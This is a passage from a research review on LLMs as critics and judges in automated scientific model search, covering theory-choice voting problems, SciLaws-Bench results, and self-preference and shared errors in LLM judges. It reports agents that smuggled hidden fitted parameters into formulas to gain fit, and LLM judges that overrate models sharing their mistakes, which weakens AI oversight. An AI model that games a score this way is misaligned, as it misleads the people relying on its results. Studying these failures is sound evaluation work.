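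Asking an LLM to write tests does not remove the need for judgement. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 cases in which agents submitted wrong engineering code after checking it themselves. The tests missed important conditions in 73% of these cases and contained the same error as the code in 28.5%. In 70%, the agents relied on generic consistency checks. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that test suites caught at most about 30% of faults in LLM-written code, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and descriptions of the intended behaviour. That study kept only the hardest faults, so the figure for ordinary faults would be higher.

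### Readability

There is less evidence on how well LLMs judge readability. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM judges gave readability less weight than developers did in code completion, and more often discounted clarity in code editing. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM scores correlated fairly well with human scores on some software tasks and less well on others. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that one such comparison used only two human raters.

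The review *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) reports that researchers mostly use automatic tools to measure maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change code. These tools can't replace a reader. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o removed "code smells", patterns that such tools treat as signs of bad design, but made the code harder to read. Maintainability matters less for a one-page candidate than for a large program, but readability still matters because some faults can be found only by reading the code.

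### Faults that need a reader

One of DisCo's published models is deterministic, uses no future data and returns proper probabilities, so it passes every check, but it has no coherent psychological interpretation. This model, the best planning model that DisCo found without a psychological starting model, keeps two second-stage values in a list. When it learns from a reward, it uses the list as the values of the two actions. When it updates the first-stage choice, it looks up the same list by state, as if the list held the values of the two states. The same number therefore represents the value of choosing the left option in one line of code and the value of being in the first state in another.

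Code that computes a sensible model can also mislabel its parameters. In two of the printed models, a comment calls the parameter γ a decay factor. One model multiplies old values by γ, so nothing decays when γ = 1, while the other multiplies them by 1 − γ, so everything does. This difference may explain why γ correlated with questionnaire scores for obsessive-compulsive symptoms at −0.12 in two runs and +0.12 in a third, although all three runs ended with exactly the same BIC. Anyone who relied on the label alone would draw opposite conclusions about the same people from these runs.

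In the best hybrid model, a comment describes one parameter as a bias towards avoiding previously punished actions. But the parameter can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value makes the model repeat those actions. No test of the code's output would reveal this error, because the comment does not affect the output.

A current LLM might well find all of these faults, given how the six LLMs did on short programs, but nobody seems to have measured this on scientific models. Once a reader has found a fault, ordinary code can often check for it. For the faulty planning model, a test could reward an option in one state and confirm that the predictions for the other state don't change. That test would be wrong for a theory in which people carry values over between states, so whoever writes the test has to know which theory the code is meant to express.

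## Choosing among candidates when the criteria conflict

A model search can end with several candidates with sound code, each best on a different criterion. In a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that shared criteria cannot settle such a case. He listed five that scientists broadly accept: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists who accept all five can still choose different theories without either making a mistake, because they may interpret or weigh the criteria differently.

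One of Kuhn's examples was the choice between Copernicus's sun-centred system and Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's, and it conflicted with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones by placing the Earth at the centre. The calculations took about as much work in both systems, but Copernicus needed less machinery to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, so whether his system was simpler depended on what one counted. An astronomer in 1550 could reasonably have chosen either system.

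Kuhn thought it was useful for scientists to disagree when criteria conflict, because some develop a new theory while others defend the old one. But an automated search that has to return one model must resolve the conflict. Someone has to either write a rule for combining the criteria or let an LLM combine them without a written rule.

### A vote with no winner

One obvious rule is to treat each criterion as a voter. Suppose three criteria rank three candidates like this:

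| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | A | B | C |
| Parsimony | B | C | A |
| Plausibility | C | A | B |

Majority voting can fail when three candidate models, A, B and C, are compared on fit, plausibility and parsimony, and each criterion counts as one vote. For example, A may beat B on fit and plausibility, B may beat C on fit and parsimony, and C may beat A on parsimony and plausibility. Every candidate then loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no winner.

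If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a search that compares each new candidate with the current best would still return a winner, but it would always be the candidate that arrives last. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The result therefore depends on the order in which the generator happened to write the models.

Such cycles are not very common. If the candidates' rankings on three criteria were random, majority voting would have no winner about 6% of the time with three candidates and 16% with five. The risk grows with the number of candidates, and one GeCCo run produces thirty.

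Other voting rules have other faults. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
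- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the cycle shows. Ranking candidates by fit alone meets the first three but makes fit a dictator, meaning that it determines the ranking whatever the other criteria favor. Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to science by putting criteria in the place of voters. Kuhn had argued that no single rule for choosing theories is the correct one, which leaves room for many acceptable rules, but if Arrow's conditions are reasonable demands on theory choice, no rule is acceptable.

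Okasha also described a way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow's proof assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so the rule cannot take into account that A fits far better than B but is only slightly less plausible than C. If the criteria give numerical scores, and a point on one criterion is comparable with a point on another, a rule can add up the scores and meet the remaining conditions. Statisticians already do this for fit and parsimony, which AIC and BIC both put on one scale.

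Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to science. Voters can change their minds, so a voting rule must work for every possible set of rankings. But the simplicity of a given theory is fixed. If B has fewer parameters than A, a rule for choosing between them need not cover the case in which A has fewer. With fewer combinations to cover, rules that meet Arrow's other conditions may exist.

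This reply is good for a one-off choice between known theories, but it helps less with an automated search, which faces new candidates in every round and needs one rule for all of them. If the rule has to ignore the candidates' names, as it should, almost any combination of rankings can eventually turn up. For a model search, numerical scores are the more useful solution.

### The judgement inside the weights

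Suppose a critic scores the three candidates from 0 to 10, consistent with the rankings above. The last three columns give each candidate's average under three sets of weights.

| Candidate | Fit | Parsimony | Plausibility | Equal weights | Fit counts double | Parsimony counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.00 | **6.75** | 5.25 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6.33 | 6.50 | **7.00** |
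| C | 4 | 7 | 9 | **6.67** | 6.00 | 6.75 |

Each set of weights produces a different clear winner. The weights depend on what someone wants from a model. A hospital that needs to forecast relapses has good reason to give fit most of the weight. A psychologist who wants to know how people learn may accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a believable mechanism. More data about the candidates would not show whether the hospital or the psychologist is right, because they want different things.

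Equal weights are also a choice, and so is the scale used for each criterion. A common method is to rescale each criterion so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose P scores 0.6 on fit and 0.5 on plausibility, and Q scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the only other candidate has a fit of 0 and a plausibility of 0.8, Q wins after rescaling, with an average of 0.92 to P's 0.50. If the other candidate instead has a fit of 0.55 and a plausibility of 0, P wins by 0.78 to 0.50. P and Q have the same original scores in both cases, and the third candidate comes last both times. This breaks Arrow's condition that a third option shouldn't affect how two others are ranked, and in a model search it means that which of two good candidates is kept can depend on a bad one.

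Statistical theory can supply the weights for fit and parsimony. Someone still has to choose between BIC and AIC, which picked different winners in the earlier example with 200 choices, but each has a stated purpose. Plausibility has no comparable formula. A Bayesian would avoid weights by expressing plausibility as a prior probability and multiplying it by the probability of the data under the model. This would replace the value judgement with a factual one, but someone would still have to judge how probable each mechanism was before seeing the data.

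When an LLM critic returns one overall score, as Gemini did in the microscopy study, the score may come without stated weights for the criteria. Readers then can't see how the critic balanced the criteria, and the weights may change from one candidate to the next. If the critic scored each criterion separately and ordinary code computed the weighted sum, people could read and dispute the weights.

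Some teams avoid weighting criteria by turning one of them into an entry requirement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, from September 2026, used this approach to create test problems from new laws that resembled published ones. LLM agents proposed variants, and an LLM judge chose among those that fit the data adequately. The judge considered physical plausibility, simplicity and consistency with the original problem, and ignored any further differences in fit. This suited the purpose because any sensible law would have made a good test problem. In a real search, researchers would still make a value judgement when setting the threshold, and a slightly stricter threshold could exclude the candidate that would otherwise have won.

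### Do discovery systems lack taste?

People often make these trade-offs without stating any weights, and scientists call the ability to do this well "taste". *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026), a review of how physicists detect and handle wrong models, defines taste as a physicist's intuition for which of several explanations that fit the data is most likely to hold in new situations. The review says that current LLM-based discovery systems do not appear to have this intuition.

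Their example is the Lorentz transformations, which relate the measurements of observers moving at different speeds. Physicists first introduced these equations ad hoc to fit the results of electromagnetic experiments. Einstein later derived them from simple principles, including the constant speed of light. Both accounts predicted the same observations, so a score based on fit could not have distinguished them. However, only Einstein's extended easily to situations that nobody had yet considered.

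Cruz-Martinez and colleagues think much of taste consists of preferring simple explanations, preferring ones that connect to existing theory, and distrusting laws that fit one range of conditions through the wrong mechanism. A rubric could include all of these, but they think taste is the part of science that a system is least likely to learn from text. They expect automated systems to be most useful for generating and testing large numbers of alternatives, which takes more effort than people can usually spare. But the same systems can produce a hundred plausible explanations for any anomaly, and people would still have to sort through them.

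The review argues this but does not test it. SciLaws-Bench, introduced in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, provides some of the best evidence so far because it separately measures how well LLMs propose laws, check them and choose among them.

### How SciLaws-Bench scores a law

SciLaws-Bench has 118 problems from six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. For each problem, an LLM agent receives real data and has up to 30 turns to analyse them with Python before submitting a formula. The 14 LLMs tested include GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

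Each formula gets two scores. The fit score compares its error on held-out data with that of the best published formula. For most error measures, it is

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula / error of the best published formula)

with negative values raised to 0. Matching the best published formula scores 0.5, halving its error scores 0.75, and doubling it scores 0.

The validity score is the share of rubric items that the formula satisfies. The researchers drew up a rubric for each problem from the source papers, had people check the important items, and then froze it. Some items concern behaviour, such as whether the output stays positive, rises when it should or approaches a known limit. Others concern structure, such as whether the formula contains a physically meaningful term. The judge is GPT-5.4-mini, an LLM that can run code. It evaluates the formula over a grid of inputs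 and marks each item yes or no, with a line of evidence. It is instructed to prefer computed evidence and not to judge the accuracy of the coefficients, which the fit score measures.

The rubric for every problem also includes an anti-hacking check for hidden extra parameters, for example in a lookup table, in averages copied from the data or in a long list of fitted constants. A formula that fails this check gets a validity score of 0, even if it satisfies every other item. Failure rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3% (11 of 118 problems) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 failed on one problem and Claude Opus 5.5 on three. The agents' instructions did not include the rubric, so these failures came from pursuing fit rather than from trying to satisfy the judge.

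To test the judge, five researchers with scientific training marked the same rubric items for 135 submissions, without knowing the judge's verdicts or which LLM had written each formula. That gave 892 yes-or-no decisions. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 92% of them. Two judges who mostly say yes will often agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

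Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.82, which implies that chance alone would have produced roughly 55% agreement. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.82 to 0.91, averaging 0.87, so the judge did about as well as the least consistent pair. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because it was compared with a majority vote of five people, which is less noisy than one person's verdicts. Still, this is strong evidence that a small LLM with a specific rubric and the ability to run code can check individual items nearly as well as experts. The result doesn't show that the rubrics were complete, because the experts marked the same items that the judge did.

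### Good fit and validity often diverge

Fit and validity were only weakly related, so the better-fitting of two laws was often not the more valid one. The researchers compared all 9,279 pairs of submissions to the same problem that had different fit scores. The better-fitting law was more valid in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected if the two scores were unrelated. The figure rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, a very large gap.

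The way ties are counted pulls the result towards 50%, and ties are probably common because each rubric has only a handful of items. But fit is a poor guide to validity even after allowing for this. Even if 40% of the pairs were ties, the better-fitting law would have been more valid in only 56% of the rest.

One problem concerned how readily gold atoms absorb neutrons of different energies. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting law, with a fit score of 0.73, so a search that ranked laws by fit would have chosen it. But its formula included a second absorption peak near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. The law satisfied two of the five rubric items and failed the anti-hacking check, so its validity was 0.

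Averages can hide this problem. In another part of the benchmark, agents query a simulator and try to recover its hidden equation. LLMs with higher average fit scores on the real data also recovered more of the hidden equations, with a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen LLMs. Within GPT-6's results, the correlation across problems was only 0.06. Fit scores are therefore quite informative about which LLM is better overall, but a critic in a model search has to judge individual formulas, and the scores provide almost no information about which of an LLM's formulas to trust.

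### Picking a winner from twenty attempts

The researchers then tested selection directly, using GPT-5.4-mini as both generator and selector:

1. For each of the 118 problems, the LLM made 20 independent attempts, each ending in a formula.
2. The researchers divided the 20 formulas into four groups of five.
3. The same LLM received the problem description, the training data and the five formulas in a group, and picked a winner. The average score of the four group winners is the result for 5 attempts.
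4. It then picked one of the four winners, which gives the result for 20 attempts.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the scores that would result from always choosing the formula with the highest fit, or always choosing the one with the highest validity. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best available validity by 5.3. The fit and validity of the LLM's choices each improved by less than 2 points.

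Many of the losses had nothing to do with conflict between criteria. In 60% of the groups of five, GPT-5.4-mini picked a formula that was Pareto-dominated by another in the group, meaning the other scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. For example, a formula with a fit of 0.55 and a validity of 0.80 Pareto-dominates one with 0.50 and 0.80. Anyone who gives some weight to both fit and validity should prefer the first, whatever the exact weights.

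If fit and validity were unrelated and never tied, a random pick from five formulas would be dominated about 54% of the time, because on average about 2.3 of the five would have no rival that dominated them. Ties in validity raise that figure, up to a maximum of 80% if all five formulas are equally valid. The LLM's 60% is therefore about what a selector with little or no skill would achieve. The LLM probably had some skill, because random choice would have gained nothing from the extra attempts.

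The perfect selector is also an unfair standard for fit. It uses the results on the held-out data, where some formulas come out on top by luck, so no real selector could match it. The standard is fairer for validity, because anyone can answer most of the rubric's questions by running the formula. GPT-5.4-mini could answer them reliably as the judge, but as the selector it apparently did not check them or gave the answers little weight.

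The comparison between the two roles isn't controlled. The judge had a rubric and instructions to run each formula on test inputs, while the selector had only the problem description and the training data. The selector was also choosing among its own formulas, so the mistaken assumptions that produced them may also have affected its choice (see the next section). A simple follow-up would be to give the selector the rubric, or to have ordinary code pick the formula that satisfies the most rubric items. That would show how much of the loss comes from poor judgement and how much from lacking the criteria.

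Stronger LLMs may also choose better. The researchers ran the twenty-attempt test only with GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked thirteenth of fourteen on fit. For the 66 problems that have one set of parameters for all the data, they also examined single attempts, in which agents usually try several formulas before submitting one. They reran the agents' code to recover the earlier formulas, then scored them on the held-out data. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula beat the one it submitted by an average of 0.14 on the fit score. This is a large gap: when the score is based on error, it equals 28% of the best published formula's error. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

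Several of the weaker LLMs had found formulas about as good as the leaders' and then submitted worse ones, so a good part of the leaders' advantage came from choosing which formula to submit. This suggests that selection improves as LLMs do. But the comparison covers only fit, which an agent can estimate by testing on part of its training data. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 chooses well when fit and validity conflict. GPT-6's average validity score was 82.9, compared with 81.8 for its predecessor GPT-5.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

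### Agreement depends on the criterion

The high agreement on rubric items in SciLaws-Bench doesn't carry over to every criterion. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents work out what the parts of small neural networks do. The networks performed simple tasks, such as tracking what fraction of the letters so far were x, and the researchers knew in advance what each part did. An agent observed a part, proposed a hypothesis about its function and designed an experiment to test it.

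Two graduate students and two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the results on three criteria. Khan and colleagues took the lower of the two human ratings and the lower of the two LLM ratings, then compared them. The table shows the kappa values.

| Criterion | Between the two people | Between people and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent describe the network's overall task correctly? | 0.96 | 0.86 |
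| Does it describe the part's function correctly? | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Would the proposed experiment really test the hypothesis? | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The raters could compare the two descriptions with a correct answer, but to judge the experiment they had to work out what its result would rule out. In one case, the agent claimed that a part averages information over all the earlier letters, and proposed disabling it to see whether the output got worse. A worse output would show that the part matters, but not that it computes an average, so the plan counted as only partly sound.

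The two human raters disagreed with each other about such cases at least as much as the LLM judges disagreed with them. On this evidence, an LLM judge is no worse than a second human rater, but neither is reliable, so Khan and colleagues left the criterion out of their benchmark's official scores. Unfortunately, this weak criterion is the closest of the three to what a critic needs when two candidates fit equally well, because the critic then has to recognise which evidence would tell them apart.

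In a model search, a single figure for a critic's overall agreement with experts is not very informative. Its agreement might be 0.86 on whether the code does what its description claims, but 0.48 on whether a proposed test is decisive. In a weighted sum, the unreliable score adds noise to the reliable one. The weights should therefore depend on both how well the critic judges each criterion and how much people care about it.

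### Choosing between research proposals

There is little direct evidence on how well LLMs choose between scientific models as a whole. In the closest tests, they judge research proposals. This evidence is indirect because a proposal describes work not yet done, while a candidate model comes with code, data and a fit score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. Four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

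The highest-scoring LLM, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would score 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each LLM's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the LLMs were statistically close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest LLMs on other tasks.

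Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs that answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. That sample is tiny, but those 18 pairs are more like a model search because both proposals in each pair address the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that LLMs give too much weight to how directly such proposals answer the question. A critic with the same bias might favour a candidate model that follows the task description closely over one with a better idea.

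In these results, an LLM's general ability poorly predicts how well it judges proposals, though the margins of error are wide. In SciLaws-Bench, however, the strongest LLMs were also better at choosing among their own formulas within a run. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can test a formula on data, but there is no comparable test for a proposal.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched in only an estimated 53% of pairs. Discussion and a restriction to confident judgements raised this to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it to 77%. The benchmark therefore measures performance on the clearest cases, and on an ordinary pair of proposals a single human reviewer may not do much better than chance. Anyone considering replacing human reviewers with an LLM should compare it with what one reviewer achieves in practice. If humans continue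 to make the choice, they should probably discuss their disagreements, since that seems to help.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead examined taste through what LLMs propose. Six LLMs read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. The LLMs chose much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings by experts, the proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. These results fit the claim that LLMs lack taste, but the experts were only predicting success, and reviewers tend to undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

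### Checking an item and picking the best

One SciLaws-Bench problem illustrates why a critic that is good at checking models can still be poor at choosing among them. Agents had to describe how a proton's electric response changes as electrons strike it harder. They had 37 measurements at collision strengths up to 1.83 on the scale used, and had to predict the response at strengths between 2.07 and 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini fitted several types of formula that all matched the measurements about equally well, but their predictions at a strength of 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

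The rubric did not solve this problem. Eight of the fourteen LLMs submitted formulas with a fit score of 0, meaning their error was at least twice that of the best published formula. Seven of those eight formulas satisfied every rubric item, so they behaved as a physicist would expect in every respect the rubric listed.

Each rubric item covers one property of one candidate. For example, whether a formula ever gives a negative value has a definite answer, which a critic that can run code can find without judging the formula's overall merit. Choosing the best candidate requires comparing several properties, deciding how much each matters, and guessing how each candidate will behave where there are no data. A kappa of 0.82 on rubric items therefore doesn't show how well the same LLM would choose among candidates.

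Once a critic or a program has scored each criterion separately, ordinary code can make part of the choice by discarding every candidate that another one Pareto-dominates. This requires neither taste nor weights, and it would have prevented many of GPT-5.4-mini's bad choices if the scores had been available. The filter helps less when there are more criteria. With thirty candidates and unrelated criteria, an average of about 4 candidates would survive with two criteria, 9 with three and 14 with four. Errors in the scores would also sometimes eliminate a good candidate, so the filter should ignore small differences.

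The survivors are the candidates that reasonable people can disagree about, like A, B and C in the voting example. People can choose among them by setting weights before the search or by reading the models afterwards. Running an experiment for which the survivors predict different results would often be better than either. For the proton, a single accurate measurement at a strength of 5.85 would have eliminated most of GPT-5.4-mini's formulas.

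## Self-review and shared errors

GPT-5.4-mini did little better than chance when it chose among its own formulas in SciLaws-Bench, possibly because it judged them using the same wrong assumptions it had used to write them. Any critic whose knowledge overlaps with the generator's runs this risk, whether it is the same model, a model from the same family (as with Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet), or another company's model trained on much the same text.

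Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A shared error is a mistake the critic misses because it would make the same one, not because it favours its own work. Suppose an LLM has learned incorrectly that the Rescorla–Wagner rule updates the estimates for both slot machines after every play. It would write this bug as the generator and miss it as the critic. It would also miss the bug in a person's program, as would any other LLM with the same misconception. Hiding who wrote the code might remove self-preference, but the critic would still miss the bug.

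### What a shared misconception costs

Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates, 30 of them flawed, and a critic accepts all 70 sound ones. The critic misses 20% of flaws in tests on other people's models, but it might miss 70% of this generator's flaws if most of them come from misconceptions that the critic shares.

| | Flawed candidates accepted | Flawed share of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|
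| No critic | 30 | 30% |
| Critic misses 20% of flaws | 6 | 8% |
| Critic misses 70% of flaws | 21 | 23% |

The critic is equally accurate on other people's models in both cases, so only a test on this generator's own mistakes would reveal the 70%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two judges who read the same false claims. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, the share that both accept is

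both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two judges who each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% if their errors are independent, 9.8% if ρ is 0.36, and the full 20% if they always err together.

### Whether judges favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve LLMs from five families judge outputs one rubric item at a time. For two of the three benchmarks, ordinary code could determine the correct verdict. They measured how often a judge passed an output on items it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

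On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. On a medical benchmark with more subjective items, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4 to 5 points out of 100, though the benchmark's instruction-following items, which are easier to verify, showed comparatively little bias. An objective criterion is therefore not enough to prevent bias, because it can still be hard to apply. Predicting a test result requires tracing the program correctly, which is harder than spotting a comma.

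Extreme favouritism could explain GPT-5's ratio of 20, but so could a shared error. If GPT-5's code fails a test because GPT-5 misread the problem, it may well misread the problem again when it judges the code. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve judges, which barely reflects which problems GPT-5 in particular misunderstands.

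In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of LLM judges' measured preference for their own answers is really self-preference. When a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer to a question, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. Any preference that remains after the swap can't be self-preference. They applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models. On average, the judges' uncertainty about questions they had failed accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

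On one set of open-ended requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. This self-preference was about zero for the smallest Qwen model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the judges in the study were small or old, so the 89.6% figure may not hold for current LLMs.

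This result does not make self-review safe. Qwen2.5-7B still assigned more than a third of its probability to the worse answer, and a flawed candidate does the same damage whether the critic accepts it because it favours its own output or because it fails to detect the flaw.

### Hidden names and false labels

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found self-preference in eight newer LLMs, two from each of four families. The LLMs answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, an LLM ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 100 questions ranked without a rubric, the average gap was 1.26. Revealing the models' names lowered it by only 0.09.

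Judges also placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, but combining it with the 1.22 gives a rough estimate for the sibling alone. Compared with judges from other families, a model raised its own answer by about 1.4 positions and its sibling's by about 1.2. On these figures, replacing self-review with a critic from the same family would achieve little.

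The study has no independent measure of which answers were best, because the physicians' review was incomplete. If a model prefers a certain kind of evidence, it will use that evidence in its own answers and rank answers that use it higher, which would look the same as favouring its own answers.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten LLMs each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale. The researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With these adjustments, when judges were not told which LLM had chosen each set, they favored their own by 0.003 points.

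They next told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. For research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

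These findings are compatible if most measured self-preference comes from a model using the same knowledge and standards to write and to judge. That would explain why the effect persists in the medical study, since hiding names doesn't change the model's standards. It would also explain why the effect mostly disappears when Roytburg and colleagues control for what the judge doesn't know, and when Chae and colleagues leave little room for error. Actual favouritism is clearest when someone tells the judge that the work is its own.

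It is less clear why "your own" raised scores while real model names slightly reduced the bias. One guess is that an LLM may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Either way, a critic that works in the same conversation as the generator can see that the candidate is its own. Running the critic in a fresh session, with no mention of the author, removes that cue with almost no extra effort.

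Rubrics may still reduce self-preference despite the medical result. The judges in that study scored five criteria but then ranked the answers by overall judgement, so the ranking didn't have to follow the scores. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), making judges compare answers one dimension at a time cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%. A rubric probably helps more when code computes the verdict from the separate scores.

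### The same mistakes in different models

LLMs from different families also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 LLMs on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two LLMs were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Some of the excess must come from tempting wrong options that would also fool people. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

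Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key to mark the others. They did not show this "judge" the other models' answers, so it could not favour any of them. The method still overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that LLM judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The link remained after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer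 key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 LLMs and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but later work gives no sign that the problem has gone away. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the LLMs that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

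### Critics that knew the answer

Model searches need a critic that can help a generator correct its own mistakes. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with SCALAR, a system in which a generator attempts a physics problem, a critic comments, and the generator tries again. A separate LLM judge scores each attempt against a reference solution. The three problems, taken from graduate textbooks, concerned the propagation of a quantum field, the decay of a particle, and a calculation used in string theory. The table gives the share of 300 runs per problem in which one judge, QwQ-32B, found that the generator reached an acceptable solution.

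| Generator | Critic | Propagation | Decay | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | The same model | 64.7% | 90.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 30.9% |

The critic in SCALAR was given the reference solution and told not to reveal it, so it didn't have to find errors using only what it shared with the generator, as it would in self-review. SCALAR also didn't pair models from different developers, so it can't show whether an unrelated critic would do better.

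The study does show that correct information from a critic can improve solutions, even when the critic is the same model as the generator. The 70B model's average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7 out of 100 over the dialogue. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts, since a run stopped once a solution passed. On the string-theory problem, most runs failed in all three pairings even though the critic had the answer, so finding an error doesn't guarantee that the generator can repair it. Constructive comments gave Haiku better average scores than strict or adversarial ones, but feedback style made no reliable difference to the DeepSeek models' scores.

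Sonnet, which is from the same model family as Haiku, also scored Haiku's work. On the string-theory problem, Sonnet passed about 1% of the runs, while QwQ-32B passed 31% of them. Differences in strictness between judges can therefore easily outweigh any family preference.

### A critic from another family

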